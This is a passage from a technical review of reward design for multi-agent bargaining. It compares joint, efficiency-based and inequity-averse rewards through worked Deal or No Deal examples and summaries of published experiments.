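An agent needs a larger w before it will give up points of its own. In a move from (10, 0) to (8, 7), Alice loses 2 points and Bob gains 7, so her reward rises when 7w > 2(1 − w), or w > 2/9. Beyond (8, 7), she loses 2 points along the frontier for each point Bob gains. These steps raise her reward when w > 2(1 − w), or w > 2/3, and her reward is then highest at (2, 10). Bob starts from (2, 10). If he moves to (8, 7), he loses 3 points and Alice gains 6, which raises his reward when w > 1/3. Giving up his last 7 points so that Alice gains 2 more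 raises his reward only when w > 7/9.

| Weight on the partner | Alice's best deal | Bob's best deal |
|---|---|---|
| below 2/9 | (10, 0) | (2, 10) |
| 2/9 to 1/3 | (8, 7) | (2, 10) |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | (8, 7) | (8, 7) |
| 2/3 to 7/9 | (2, 10) | (8, 7) |
| above 7/9 | (2, 10) | (10, 0) |

When w is between 1/3 and 2/3, Alice and Bob want the same deal and only have to find it. Above 2/3 they disagree again, this time because each prefers the deal that favours the other. Alice would give up 6 points to bring Bob 3, and as w rises further, each eventually insists that the other take nearly everything. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a weight close to 1 can teach an agent behaviour that is bad for itself and for the pair. If w is at most 1/2, an agent gives up its own points only when the total rises.

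A weight of exactly 1/2 always removes the conflict, because both agents then have the same reward. Whether other weights also remove it depends on the game. Suppose the two agents must split a pie, and every slice is worth the same to both. Below 1/2 each wants the whole pie, above 1/2 each wants the other to have it, and at 1/2 neither cares who gets what. A wide range of weights works for Alice and Bob only because they value the hat and the balls so differently. The right weight also depends on the units of the two utilities.

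### When the designer controls only one agent

A designer can often set one agent's reward but not the other's. Peysakhovich and Lerer studied this case in the *Stag Hunt*, a game in which two players each choose between hunting a stag and foraging. Hunting together gives both players their highest payoff, foraging gives a safe payoff, and hunting alone gives the lowest. A player who doubts that the other will hunt therefore does better to forage.

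Suppose two players each get 2 from hunting together, while a player gets 1 from foraging and −2 from hunting alone. A player that counts only its own payoff will hunt only if it thinks its partner is at least 75% likely to hunt. If it weights both payoffs equally (w = 1/2), it also counts the loss a hunting partner would suffer if it foraged, and the threshold falls to 37.5%. Because it hunts more readily, hunting becomes safer for its partner, who learns to hunt too. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that in two-player Stag Hunts, increasing the weight either player puts on the other's payoff enlarges the set of starting beliefs from which the pair learns to hunt together. In their simulations, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two, and its own long-run score rose.

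This is a good argument for a prosocial reward even when the designer cares only about his own agent, but it doesn't apply directly to bargaining. In a Stag Hunt both players rank the stable outcomes in the same order, whereas Alice and Bob rank (10, 0) and (2, 10) in opposite orders. A prosocial reward doesn't always work in Stag Hunts either. In a five-player version where the payoff depended on the player who made the least effort, making even several agents prosocial sometimes didn't help.

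A third party who controls neither agent can try to change their incentives. Baumann trained a planning agent to raise the sum of the learners' payoffs by giving them bonuses and penalties. In simple games where the learners would otherwise mostly have defected, they learned to cooperate. In some of these games they kept cooperating after he switched the planner off, while in others cooperation needed continuing intervention.

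### Proposals, messages and a joint reward

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao et al., 2018) provides the most direct comparison of individual and shared rewards in bargaining. Two neural networks divided a pool containing three types of item, and each knew only its own values for them. Each network's reward was its own gain in one condition and the sum of both gains in the other. The networks learned entirely by reinforcement, without imitating human dialogues.

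On each turn an agent produced a proposed division and a message made of symbols that had no meaning until the agents gave them one. The researchers could show the partner the proposal, the message, both or neither. Accepted proposals were binding, but messages were not (economists call such messages *cheap talk*). Games ended after a random number of turns, so neither agent could count on making the final proposal. The table shows the average joint utility as a share of the highest possible, over 20 training runs with 128 test games each.

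| Reward | Proposals visible | Messages visible | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own gain | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Joint | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The joint reward produced a higher total in every column, and most of the improvement required no communication. If an item is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10 to each agent, giving the whole pool to one of them captures roughly 75% of the best total on average. If one agent instead keeps only the items worth more than 5 to it and leaves the rest to its partner, they capture about 94%, without either learning anything about the other. The results are close to these two figures. Own-gain agents that could see only messages randomly alternated in taking all the items and scored 0.75, while joint-reward agents that could see nothing scored 0.95.

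When the joint-reward agents could also send messages, their score rose to 0.99. In one game the pool held four items of the first type, five of the second and one of the third. The three types were worth 1, 7 and 9 points per item to A, and 7, 0 and 10 to B. Neither agent saw the other's plan. A first planned to keep the five items of the second type and the one item of the third, for a joint utility of 72. After a message from B, A gave up the third-type item, which was worth one point more to B, and this raised the joint utility to its maximum of 73.

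To find out what the messages meant, Cao and colleagues trained another network to predict the agents' private values from the item pool and the messages. For joint-reward pairs, it predicted 81% of B's values correctly, but only 26% of A's (chance was 20%). So B had learned to communicate its values, and A used them to work out the division. Messages between own-gain agents were mostly one repeated symbol, and the predictions were little better than chance for either agent.

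This agrees with the economic theory of cheap talk, which began with Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 work. If Bob cares only about his own share, he does best to claim that he values everything highly, whatever his true values. Alice then learns nothing from the claim and may as well ignore it. With a common reward, Bob has no reason to mislead her. Agents rewarded only for their own gain could still bargain through proposals, because an accepted proposal was binding. They divided the pool about evenly, and each accepted clearly less than it had first demanded.

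Proposals helped the joint-reward agents less than messages did. In games of random length, pairs that could see only proposals scored slightly below pairs with no communication. When every game allowed ten full turns, the pairs with proposals did better than those with no communication, and Cao and colleagues infer that they were slowly learning to use the proposals as signals. With both channels open, the joint-reward agents could have scored 0.99 by ignoring the proposals, but they scored 0.92, below the pairs with no communication. Cao and colleagues suspect that the agents settled early in training on the proposals, which already had a meaning, and never discovered the better code in the messages.

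### Why a common reward can still fail

When agents learn from their joint utility, both receive the same reward regardless of what each contributed. Suppose Alice and Bob use the credit formula of Lewis and colleagues and have been averaging a joint utility of 10. Bob offers (7, 7), Alice turns it down, and they settle on a deal totalling 8. Because 8 is below their average, everything said in that conversation receives negative credit. Bob's offer becomes less probable, although it was the most sensible proposal either of them made. Had Alice accepted it, the total of 14 would also have rewarded her opening demand for nearly the whole pool. Over thousands of negotiations these errors tend to average out, since good offers precede good deals more often than bad ones do. But learning is slower, and the partner's behaviour keeps changing in the meantime.

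Liu, Singh and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Rewards for Cooperative Agents*, point out that a reward both defines success and guides the agent towards it. They tested whether one reward should do both. Two simulated agents shared a score for gathering food and maintaining a shelter. The agents could not communicate and could plan only a limited number of moves ahead. In one version, both planned with the shared score. In the other, each agent also had a personal bonus or penalty for visiting places it had not been to recently, and a learning algorithm adjusted this term to raise the shared score.

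The personal rewards led to a higher shared score at every level of computing time tested. Typically one agent acquired a bonus for exploring and gathered the food, while the other acquired a small penalty and stayed by the shelter. When the agents could plan furthest ahead, those using the shared score alone specialised at least as well. The shared score was therefore the right measure of success but a poor reward for agents that couldn't plan far ahead. The experiment tested food gathering rather than bargaining, so it doesn't show which reward a negotiator should have. Still, a small negotiator that receives a single reward at the end of a long conversation seems limited in a similar way.

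Even with perfect credit assignment, the agents may have to choose among equally good conventions. When two players with a common reward divide a pie of ten slices, every split has the same total. But if Alice demands six slices and Bob demands five, they get nothing. The meaning of a message is also a convention. Cao and colleagues trained one joint-reward agent with a community of ten partners, five of which also had a joint reward, and compared how often different pairs used each two-symbol sequence. The rank correlations between pairs ran from −0.22 to 0.27, so the agent had learned a different way of communicating with each partner.

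Finally, someone has to know the partner's true utility to compute the reward. This is easy in a simulation, where the designer assigns both sets of values, and the trained agent no longer needs the partner's values once it starts bargaining. It is much harder when the partner is a person or a firm, who may gain by misreporting. Suppose Alice is trained to maximise joint utility and uses whatever values Bob declares. He says that the hat and each ball are worth 2.5 points to him and the books nothing, which still adds up to 10. Each of these four items is worth only 2 to Alice, so she gives him all of them. By his true values, the deal is (2, 10). Compared with (8, 7), Bob gains 3 points and Alice loses 6, so joint utility falls from 15 to 12.

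### A judge's score in place of points

Many negotiations have no numerical payoffs to add. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on 1,100 invented dilemmas and used another language model to score the results. In one dilemma, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. The researchers gave two copies of the model opposing instructions for each dilemma, such as spending as little as possible and investing heavily in quality. One copy learned while the other stayed frozen. The frozen copy was taken from the current model, so it improved as training went on, unlike the partner used by Lewis and colleagues.

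The copies talked for up to seven rounds. After each round GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether they had agreed on a concrete plan. If so, the learning copy wrote up the solution and GPT-4o-mini scored it from 0 to 5. A failed negotiation scored 0. For every dilemma the system ran eight negotiations and calculated the credit for each as

(score − average score of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

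It applied this credit to the words of the negotiation but left out the final write-up, so that the model would learn to negotiate and not just to summarise well. If seven negotiations score 4 and one fails, the failure receives a credit of about −2.6 and each success about +0.4.

Agreement rose from about 92% to 97% during training, and from about 91% to 97% on held-out dilemmas. The average number of rounds needed fell from 2.3 to 1.9. A stronger judge, GPT-5.2, preferred the trained model's solutions to the original model's in 57% to 63% of the comparisons it decided consistently. A model trained towards the same objective without negotiating had a win rate of only 40% to 42% against the original. This suggests that practice at negotiating helped, but the two trained models also differed in their training questions and in how they received their scores. Anantaprayoon and colleagues did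 not test these differences separately.

This is a common reward in form, since one score represents the success of both sides, but what it measures is much less like joint utility. The judge scores how far a solution expands "Collective Agency", which combines knowledge, benevolence, power and the capacity to grow. It sees both sides' instructions but isn't asked how well the solution satisfies each of them. Without separate utilities a and b, nobody can tell whether an agreement is Pareto-efficient or whether one side gave up everything.

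The judge also scores a description of the outcome rather than the outcome itself. In the therapist example, the trained model recommended guiding the client towards a voluntary confession and claimed that this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated", but the client could refuse to confess. In Deal or No Deal, by contrast, an attractive description of a division doesn't change how many points it is worth.

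Anantaprayoon and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's scores by having GPT-5.2 rescore 100 negotiated solutions. The two models gave the same score in 28% of cases, and the correlation between their scores was only 0.24, although GPT-5.2 scored consistently when asked twice. The researchers argue that training depends on the ranking of solutions, and that GPT-5.2's average score rose with GPT-4o-mini's. But that average rose only from 3.42 for solutions that GPT-4o-mini had scored 4 to 3.58 for those it had scored 5. Training compares eight attempts at a single dilemma, and such a small average difference is weak evidence that the two models would rank those eight the same way.

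The agreement rate is easier to interpret, because the agents are rewarded directly for agreeing. GPT-4o-mini had given every agreed solution in that sample at least 2, so almost any agreement was better than failing to agree. The same is true for Alice and Bob under a common reward, because even their worst possible division totals 5 points. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that quicker agreement may mean premature compromise, and that they did not measure how well the solutions met both sides' objectives. The opposing instructions they gave the models may also have conflicted only slightly. The models agreed least often when one was told to seek a perfectly orderly plan and the other an element of chaos, and even then they agreed 82.5% of the time.

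## Rewarding Pareto efficiency directly

An agent with a joint reward gives up its own points whenever its partner gains enough as a result. A designer who only wants to prevent waste could instead reward the agent for its own gain and add a term for Pareto efficiency. Two groups of researchers have trained agents this way, one with a bonus and the other with a condition.

Kwon and colleagues gave their agent its own points plus a bonus of 1 if the deal was Pareto-efficient. They also tried dividing the agent's points by 10 first, which made the bonus as large as the highest possible score. Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018), in *Prosocial or Selfish?*, gave their agent its own points only if the deal was efficient and both sides scored above zero. Any other deal or a walkaway gave it −0.5. They call this agent prosocial, although its reward doesn't include its partner's points.

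The table applies these rewards to Alice. The deal worth (9, 0) is her opening demand for the balls, the hat and a book.

| Outcome | Efficient | Own gain | Bonus | Bonus, points divided by 10 | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | yes | 10 | 11 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| (9, 0) | no | 9 | 9 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| (8, 7) | yes | 8 | 9 | 1.8 | 8 |
| (8, 0) | no | 8 | 8 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| (7, 7) | no | 7 | 7 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
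| (2, 10) | yes | 2 | 3 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Walkaway | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

With either version of the bonus, Alice still does best by taking everything, (10, 0). The plain bonus is so small that it makes (8, 7) only as good for her as her wasteful opening demand. Dividing her points by 10 makes every efficient deal better for her than every inefficient one, so she would even prefer (2, 10) to (9, 0). The condition rules out (10, 0), because Bob scores nothing, and her best deal becomes (8, 7). But Bob's offer of (7, 7), which moving one book would make efficient, now earns her the same −0.5 as a walkaway.

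Neither reward determines how to divide the gains. Four deals meet the condition, ranging from (8, 7), which is best for Alice, to (2, 10), which is best for Bob. Efficient deals can be unfair in practice too. In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), a study of language models negotiating as buyers and sellers, Claude's deals reached the Pareto frontier most often but were frequently lopsided.

### What the bonus changed

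Kwon and colleagues used Deal or No Deal, but their agents exchanged coded moves such as "propose" and "insist" instead of English sentences. As in Lewis and colleagues' experiment, the learning agent trained against a frozen imitation model. In the test, it bargained with a different imitation model trained on more varied human dialogues. When rewarded only for its own points, the agent kept making the same unfair proposals and often failed to reach a deal.

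Adding the bonus raised the agreement rate but lowered the share of agreements that were efficient. Kwon and colleagues suspect that the bonus was too *sparse*, giving the agent too little feedback to learn from. They conclude that such rewards are hard to design by hand, and prefer their own method, in which an expert guides the agent.

About three quarters of the human agreements in the original data were efficient, so an agent that starts by imitating people should receive the bonus often, and rarity is probably not the whole problem. More likely, the agent struggles because it can't tell which deals earn the bonus, since efficiency depends on the partner's private values. Suppose Bob valued each book at 2, the hat at 3 and each ball at 1. The recorded deal, which leaves him the two books, would then be efficient and worth (8, 4). Giving him the hat instead would be inefficient, because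 it would be worth only (8, 3). Alice's values and the pool are the same as before, so she could learn which deal earns the bonus only from Bob's messages.

An agent that hasn't learned to interpret those messages will mostly learn that agreements tend to bring a bonus and walkaways never do, which alone would make it more cautious. Suppose it can accept an efficient deal worth 6 points or risk a walkaway by holding out for one worth 8. If it counts only its own points, it should hold out when its chance of success is above 75%. If its points are divided by 10 and the bonus of 1 is added, the deals are worth 1.6 and 1.8, so it needs a chance of about 89%. The extra caution could explain the higher agreement rate.

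It could also explain part of the fall in efficiency, because Kwon and colleagues measured efficiency only among agreements. If the extra deals a cautious agent closes are efficient less often than the rest, the share of agreements that are efficient falls even as the number of efficient deals rises. They don't state the size of either change in their text, so their result is good evidence that the bonus didn't make agreements more efficient, but weaker evidence that it made efficient outcomes rarer.

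### What the condition changed

Sunder and colleagues trained pairs of agents to negotiate which of six clauses to include in a contract. Each agent had a private value for every clause, a nonzero whole number. Its positive values added up to 12 and its negative values to −12, so a contract could leave it worse off than no contract. The agents took turns making offers until one accepted by repeating the other's offer, or until they had made 30 offers in total. A neural network decided how many clauses to change in the partner's last offer, and a fixed rule then changed the ones that most improved the agent's own score. The two agents learned together over 500,000 practice negotiations, without human data.

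The table gives averages over 30,000 test negotiations, with scores divided by 12. A deal counts as efficient here only if both sides also scored above zero. In the first row, two agents follow a simple rule in which each names the clauses it wants and they adopt those that both named.

| Pair | Agreement rate | Efficient, of all | Efficient, of agreements | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 79.54% | 70.39% | 88.49% | 0.50 and 0.50 |
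| Two own-gain agents | 88.31% | 74.88% | 84.79% | 0.54 and 0.69 |
| Two agents with the condition | 96.24% | 82.33% | 85.55% | 0.65 and 0.66 |
| One own-gain, one with the condition | 91.90% | 86.74% | 94.38% | 0.73 and 0.55 |

Putting both agents under the condition raised the share of all negotiations that ended in an efficient agreement by about 7.5 percentage points, mainly because more negotiations ended in agreement. If the efficient share of agreements had stayed at 84.79%, the higher agreement rate alone would have raised that share from 74.88% to 81.6%, about nine tenths of the improvement. The agreements were efficient slightly less often than those of the simple rule.

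Agreement may have risen because no agreement under the condition can give a reward below −0.5, which is also the reward for a walkaway. When time is running out, an agent therefore loses nothing by accepting any offer. An own-gain agent also receives −0.5 for a walkaway, but a bad contract can give it a much lower reward, so it sometimes has a reason to refuse.

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) describes a similar problem in a price negotiation. The reward was 0 both for sensibly walking away and for accepting a price beyond the model's limit. Earlier fine-tuning had taught the model to be selective, but reinforcement learning with this reward made it less so. The paper suggests an explicit penalty for deals beyond the limit. A designer using the condition could similarly give a harmful contract a lower reward than walking away.

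When an own-gain agent learned alongside an agent with the condition, 94.38% of their agreements were Pareto-efficient, the highest rate of any pair. But the own-gain agent scored 0.73 and its partner only 0.55. Their combined score of 1.28 was lower than the 1.31 of two agents with the condition. The best achievable average was 1.40.

Sunder and colleagues use a transcript to explain the mixed pair's efficiency. Agent A values the six clauses at −6, 12, −1, −1, −3 and −1. Agent B values them at −2, −6, −1, −1, −2 and 12. Each agent gains from only one clause, and a contract with just those two, clauses 2 and 6, gives A 11 points and B 6. When both agents had the condition, A proposed this contract at the start. B's network chose to change two clauses although only one change could help it, so the fixed rule removed clause 2 and added clause 4, which takes a point from each agent. Clause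 2 later returned but clause 4 stayed, and the agents settled on a contract worth 10 and 5. Under the condition, this contract earned each agent −0.5. With the same values, the mixed pair reached the contract worth 11 and 6.

According to Sunder and colleagues, a selfish agent refuses clauses that harm it, so clauses that are bad for both sides stay out of the agreement. But two selfish agents should then exclude such clauses at least as well, and only 84.79% of their agreements were efficient. Perhaps agents with different rewards more easily learn which of them should give way. The figures also appear to come from one trained pair of each kind, so retraining might have changed their ranking.

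### Unfamiliar partners

Sunder and colleagues also paired agents that had not trained together. One test partner was the higher-scoring of the two own-gain agents that had trained as a pair. The table shows how it performed with two other agents.

| Agent paired with the own-gain partner | Agreement rate | Efficient, of agreements | Efficient, of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-gain | 59.00% | 94.59% | 55.81% |
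| With the condition | 90.01% | 77.54% | 69.80% |

Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern with the bonus, and they also tested their agent with a partner it had not trained against. When efficiency was rewarded, agents reached more agreements, but a smaller share of those agreements were efficient. In the contract game, the total number of efficient deals still rose. The two experiments therefore conflict less than their headline results suggest.

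The overall gain didn't appear with every partner. When two agents with the condition came from different training pairs, they agreed in 97.96% of negotiations, but only 63.85% of those agreements were efficient, the lowest share of any combination of trained agents. They had evidently learned from their reward to find efficient deals with a particular partner rather than in general.

Tests with people also suggest that the condition mainly affects how often games end in agreement. Thirty-eight colleagues of the researchers played three games with each agent. The two agents with the condition reached agreement in 87% and 93% of games, compared with 74% and 72% for the two own-gain agents. Of the agreements reached, 81% and 72% were efficient for the agents with the condition, and 82% for both own-gain agents, calculated by dividing the published efficiency rates by the agreement rates. The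 players were told to maximise their own scores but earned a reward for each game in which they outscored the agent, so they had little reason to give it points even when doing so would not lower their own scores.

The same test contains the best evidence for the condition. The agents trained with it scored 0.58 and 0.57 against people, barely less than the 0.58 and 0.61 of the own-gain agents. Their human partners scored much higher, at 0.62 and 0.57, compared with 0.44 and 0.39 for the partners of the own-gain agents. However, the condition didn't make agreements more efficient.

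Several other differences could explain why the condition worked better between training partners than the bonus did in Kwon and colleagues' test. With a bonus, an agent still receives reward for wasteful deals, whereas the condition withholds it. Kwon and colleagues froze the partner during training, while Sunder and colleagues let both agents adapt. The contract agents also had a much simpler decision, because a rule chose the clauses for them, and they started without habits learned from human dialogues. No published experiment appears to vary these features one at a time.

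### Rewarding a near miss

The usefulness of a yes-or-no test depends on how many deals pass it. In the contract game, two agents that change clauses at random end with a passing deal 24.55% of the time, so untrained agents see plenty of successes and failures. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025) examines a negotiation between language models in which almost every acceptable deal is efficient. A bonus for efficiency would add the same amount to almost all of them. If efficient deals are very rare, almost every early attempt fails, and a near miss earns the same reward as a terrible deal.

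A graded reward could make that distinction, for example by subtracting a deal's distance to the frontier from the agent's own points. The recorded deal, (8, 0), would then earn Alice 6, because it lies 2 points from (10, 0). Moving to (10, 0) would raise her reward to 10, while moving to (8, 7) would raise it only to 8. The penalty gives her more reason to take the two books that are worthless to Bob, which does nothing for him.

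A designer could instead subtract the largest total gain still available without making either party worse off. That gain is 7 points for the recorded deal, (8, 0), and 1 for Bob's offer, (7, 7), so Alice's reward would be 1 for the deal, 6 for the offer and 8 for (8, 7). This measures waste better, but (10, 0) wastes nothing by this standard either and would still give her the highest reward.

An agent can also finish close to the Pareto frontier while giving its opponent nearly everything the opponent wants. In a tournament reported in *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (2020), where utilities ranged from 0 to 1, the agent RandomCounterOfferParty finished an average of 0.045 from the frontier, with a utility of 0.440 for itself and 0.957 for its opponents.

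Like a joint reward, these penalties require both parties' utilities. In Chang's three-issue game, one side weights the issues 1, 2 and 3 and the other weights them 3, 2 and 1. The frontier is then three straight lines joining (0, 6), (3, 5), (5, 3) and (6, 0). A deal worth (3, 3) is about 1.4 points from the nearest line, but changing either side's weights would move the lines. Each of Chang's agents trained only on its own points, with a reward of −1 for failing to agree.

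A language model can replace a hand-written formula for identifying Pareto-optimal outcomes. The prompts in *Reward Design with Language Models* (2023) list the possible outcomes of a simple game and ask which are Pareto-optimal, but they still have to include both players' payoffs.

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, used both players' values to check every possible division when they trained a language model on Deal or No Deal. They looked for deals that are both efficient and *envy-free*, meaning that each party values its own share at least as much as the other's. The highest score the learner could get from any such deal, divided by 10, became its benchmark, m. If z is the learner's actual score divided by 10, its reward is

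r = [σ((z − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)] / [σ((1 − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)]

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The result is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 that is steepest at the benchmark. For Alice the qualifying deals are (8, 7) and (6, 8), so m is 0.8. She would receive 1 for scoring 10 points, about 0.68 for 8 and 0.50 for 7.

This reward adjusts for how much a player could reasonably expect in each scenario, but it doesn't encourage efficiency. Although efficiency helps to set the benchmark, only Alice's own score enters the formula after that, so she receives 0.68 for both (8, 0) and (8, 7). The sellers in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) also learn from their own utility. Their reward includes penalties for failing to agree, malformed turns and long negotiations, but no term for efficiency.

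Players can sometimes detect waste without private information. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (Guy, Homolová and Gaj, 2024) studies two players who simultaneously demand part of a sum of money. If the demands fit within the sum, both players get what they asked for, and otherwise they get nothing. Each player's reward combines its own profit with a weighted term for how fully the pair uses the money. The players see each other's demands after every round, so neither has to reveal its preferences. The paper reports that this helped the players coordinate and increased their individual profits. The method works because unclaimed money is the only form of waste in the game. A reward for distributing everything would miss the seven points wasted in Alice and Bob's recorded deal, which distributed all six items.

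### Guidance without a new objective

If sparse feedback is the problem, a designer can give hints during the negotiation without changing what the agent ultimately wants. *Potential-based reward shaping* assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to each situation, and adds

F = γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

to the reward at each step, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the potential of an offer is minus the number of points it wastes. When Alice answers Bob's (7, 7) with a demand worth (8, 0), the potential falls from −1 to −7, and with γ close to 1 she immediately loses about 6 points. The potential must return to zero at the end, however, so closing that deal gives her about 7 points back. Over the whole negotiation the hints add up to the same amount whichever deal she makes.

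Shaping therefore can't make an own-gain agent prefer (8, 7) to (8, 0). If an agent already has an efficiency bonus or condition, shaping could help it find the deals that qualify. Mannion, Duggan and Howley, in *Analysing the Effects of Reward Shaping in Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, explain that this kind of shaping preserves both the set of efficient solutions and the set of *Nash equilibria*, combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. It can still change which equilibrium the agents learn, and a badly chosen potential can lead them to a worse one. Their experiments used a team of simulated tourists who spread out along a beach and shared several objectives, so the method's value in bargaining is less certain.

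Another approach leaves the reward unchanged and searches for efficient offers during bargaining. The agent in *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* (2020) does this to improve its chance of agreement. One of Chang's hand-designed opponents illustrates such a search. It decides how much to concede by mirroring its partner's last concession, then looks for the offer at that level that its partner would like best, using weights estimated from the average of the partner's past demands. If the partner first demands all of three issues and then all of the first two, the estimated weights are 2.5, 2.5 and 1. Alice can get 8 points either by keeping the hat and giving up the books or by doing the reverse. With this method, she would give Bob the hat once his demands had shown that he wanted it. She wouldn't need access to his true values, but a bad estimate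 could still leave him with the books.

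## Penalties for unequal shares, and the choice of training partner

A reward for efficiency does not determine how the two parties divide the gains. A designer who wants an even split can subtract a penalty for the gap between the parties' points. The usual formula comes from economists who were trying to explain human behaviour. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing, so a responder who cared only about money would accept any positive offer. But in experiments, most proposers offer between 40% and 50% of the sum, hardly any offer less than 20%, and responders often reject low offers.

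In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, explained this by assuming that some people dislike unequal outcomes. With two players, such a person values an outcome at

own − α × max(partner − own, 0) − β × max(own − partner, 0)

where "own" and "partner" are the two payoffs. The coefficient α is the penalty for each point by which the person is behind, and β is the penalty for each point by which the person is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, less than 1 and no greater than α, because people seem to mind being behind more than being ahead. Someone with β = 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to a poorer player. Someone with β = 1 would throw the dollar away just to reduce the lead, which they find implausible. They set no upper limit on α. At α = 4, a person who is behind would pay a dollar to cost the other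 player $1.25.

Chawla and colleagues turned this formula into a reward for bargaining agents. They set both coefficients to 0.75 and called the result "fair". Setting both to 0 gives the own-gain reward.

When a fair agent is ahead, its reward equals 0.25 × own + 0.75 × partner, which is the joint reward with a weight of w = 0.75 on the partner's points. When it is behind, its reward equals 1.75 × own − 0.75 × partner, so the weight on the partner's points becomes negative. An agent that is ahead will therefore give up a point if its partner gains at least a third of a point, and one that is behind will give up a point if its partner loses at least 2⅓ points.

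### An even split can be wasteful

The table applies the fair reward to both Alice and Bob.

| Outcome (Alice, Bob) | Efficient | Alice's reward | Bob's reward | Sum of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | yes | 2.5 | −7.5 | −5 |
| (8, 7) | yes | 7.25 | 6.25 | 13.5 |
| (7, 7) | no | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| (6, 8) | yes | 4.5 | 6.5 | 11 |
| (2, 10) | yes | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| (8, 0) | no | 2 | −6 | −4 |
| Walkaway | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

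Across all 24 allocations, Bob's reward is highest at (7, 7), where he keeps a book that is worth nothing to him. He would lose no points by giving Alice the book, but he would end up one point behind her, and his reward would fall to 6.25. Alice still prefers (8, 7). Adding the two rewards doesn't remove the problem, because the total is 14 at (7, 7) and 13.5 at (8, 7).

Smaller coefficients help only partly. When α + β < 1, the sum of the rewards is higher for (8, 7) than for the wasteful deal, but Bob still prefers the wasteful deal at any α above zero.

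The penalty for being behind is still useful, however. Under an ordinary joint reward with w = 0.75, Alice's best deal is (2, 10), because she keeps giving points away even after Bob has overtaken her. Under the fair reward, her best deal is (8, 7). The penalty also gives Bob a reason to refuse the recorded deal, (8, 0), which earns him −6, while walking away earns him 0. With α = 0.75, he does better to walk away from any deal that gives him less than 30% of the two agents' combined points. Similarly, some people took 0 points rather than give in to the stubborn agents of Lewis and colleagues.

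Like the sum and the minimum, the penalty depends on the units. Multiplying Alice's values by four moves Bob's best deal from (7, 7) to (2, 10) in the original points. Fehr and Schmidt used equal payoffs as the standard of fairness because their subjects entered the lab as equals and received their roles at random, but parties to a real negotiation may have very different needs or alternatives.

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation* adapts the formula to games outside bargaining, such as Cleanup and Harvest, in which several agents earn rewards step by step.

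The penalties promoted cooperation in that 2018 study of intertemporal social dilemmas by helping agents connect their actions with later consequences. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) still uses agents with these penalties as a baseline, alongside agents that learn from their own reward or the group's average reward. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) examines games in which the players' situations differ, so equal rewards may not be fair. In these games, each agent compares running totals that give recent rewards the most weight. Running totals are unnecessary in Deal or No Deal because agents receive all their points at the end.

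### Rewarding equality alone

In an earlier experiment, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) left the agent's own points out of its fairness reward. *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* describes how they rewarded agents for a small difference between the two parties' utilities, and gave them −1 if they reached no agreement. Such a reward is the same for good and bad equal deals. If Alice took the hat and a book and Bob took the rest, they could score (3, 3), and each agent would earn the same reward as for (7, 7).

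He and colleagues trained two kinds of agent on Deal or No Deal. One wrote its messages word by word. The other first chose a move, such as proposing a particular division, and a separate component then found a suitable sentence. The table shows how each kind performed with people.

| Agent | Reward | Agreement rate | Agent's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word | own gain | 33% | 2.9 | 1.8 |
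| Word by word | equality | 79% | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Moves first | own gain | 38% | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Moves first | equality | 77% | 4.2 | 5.4 |

With either design, the agent trained for equality scored more points for itself than the agent trained to maximise its own points. The reward was less successful at producing equality. When trained for equality, the agent that chose moves first finished an average of 1.2 points behind people, while the same design trained only by imitation scored 5.2 to their 5.0.

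The own-gain agents did badly even though their reward included a penalty for failing to agree. They had practised against a frozen imitation model that often gave in when an agent insisted for a few turns, whereas people became annoyed. An agent can't learn much from a penalty for failing to agree if its training partner rarely walks away.

### Two rewards and three partners

Chawla and colleagues varied both the reward and the training partner. They first trained an imitation model on the human dialogues, then used reinforcement learning to train an own-gain agent and a fair agent against frozen copies of it. These two agents were then frozen and used as partners to train four more, giving six agents, one for each combination of two rewards and three partners. Each of the six practised in nearly 16,000 negotiations.

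Each agent then bargained with 90 to 103 people recruited online, none of whom took part twice. The participants earned $12 an hour and could win another $10 in a lottery, with better odds for those who performed well and made an effort. Walkaways count as 0 in every column of the table except joint points per agreement.

| Reward | Training partner | Person's points | Agent's points | Joint points | Joint points per agreement | Walkaways |
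|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitation | 5.72 | 5.99 | 11.71 | 12.35 | 5.15% |
| Fair | Fair | 5.87 | 6.04 | 11.91 | 12.67 | 6.00% |
| Fair | Own-gain | 5.59 | 5.80 | 11.39 | 12.01 | 5.15% |
| Own gain | Imitation | 4.70 | 5.58 | 10.28 | 12.82 | 19.79% |
| Own gain | Fair | 4.59 | 5.20 | 9.79 | 12.96 | 24.44% |
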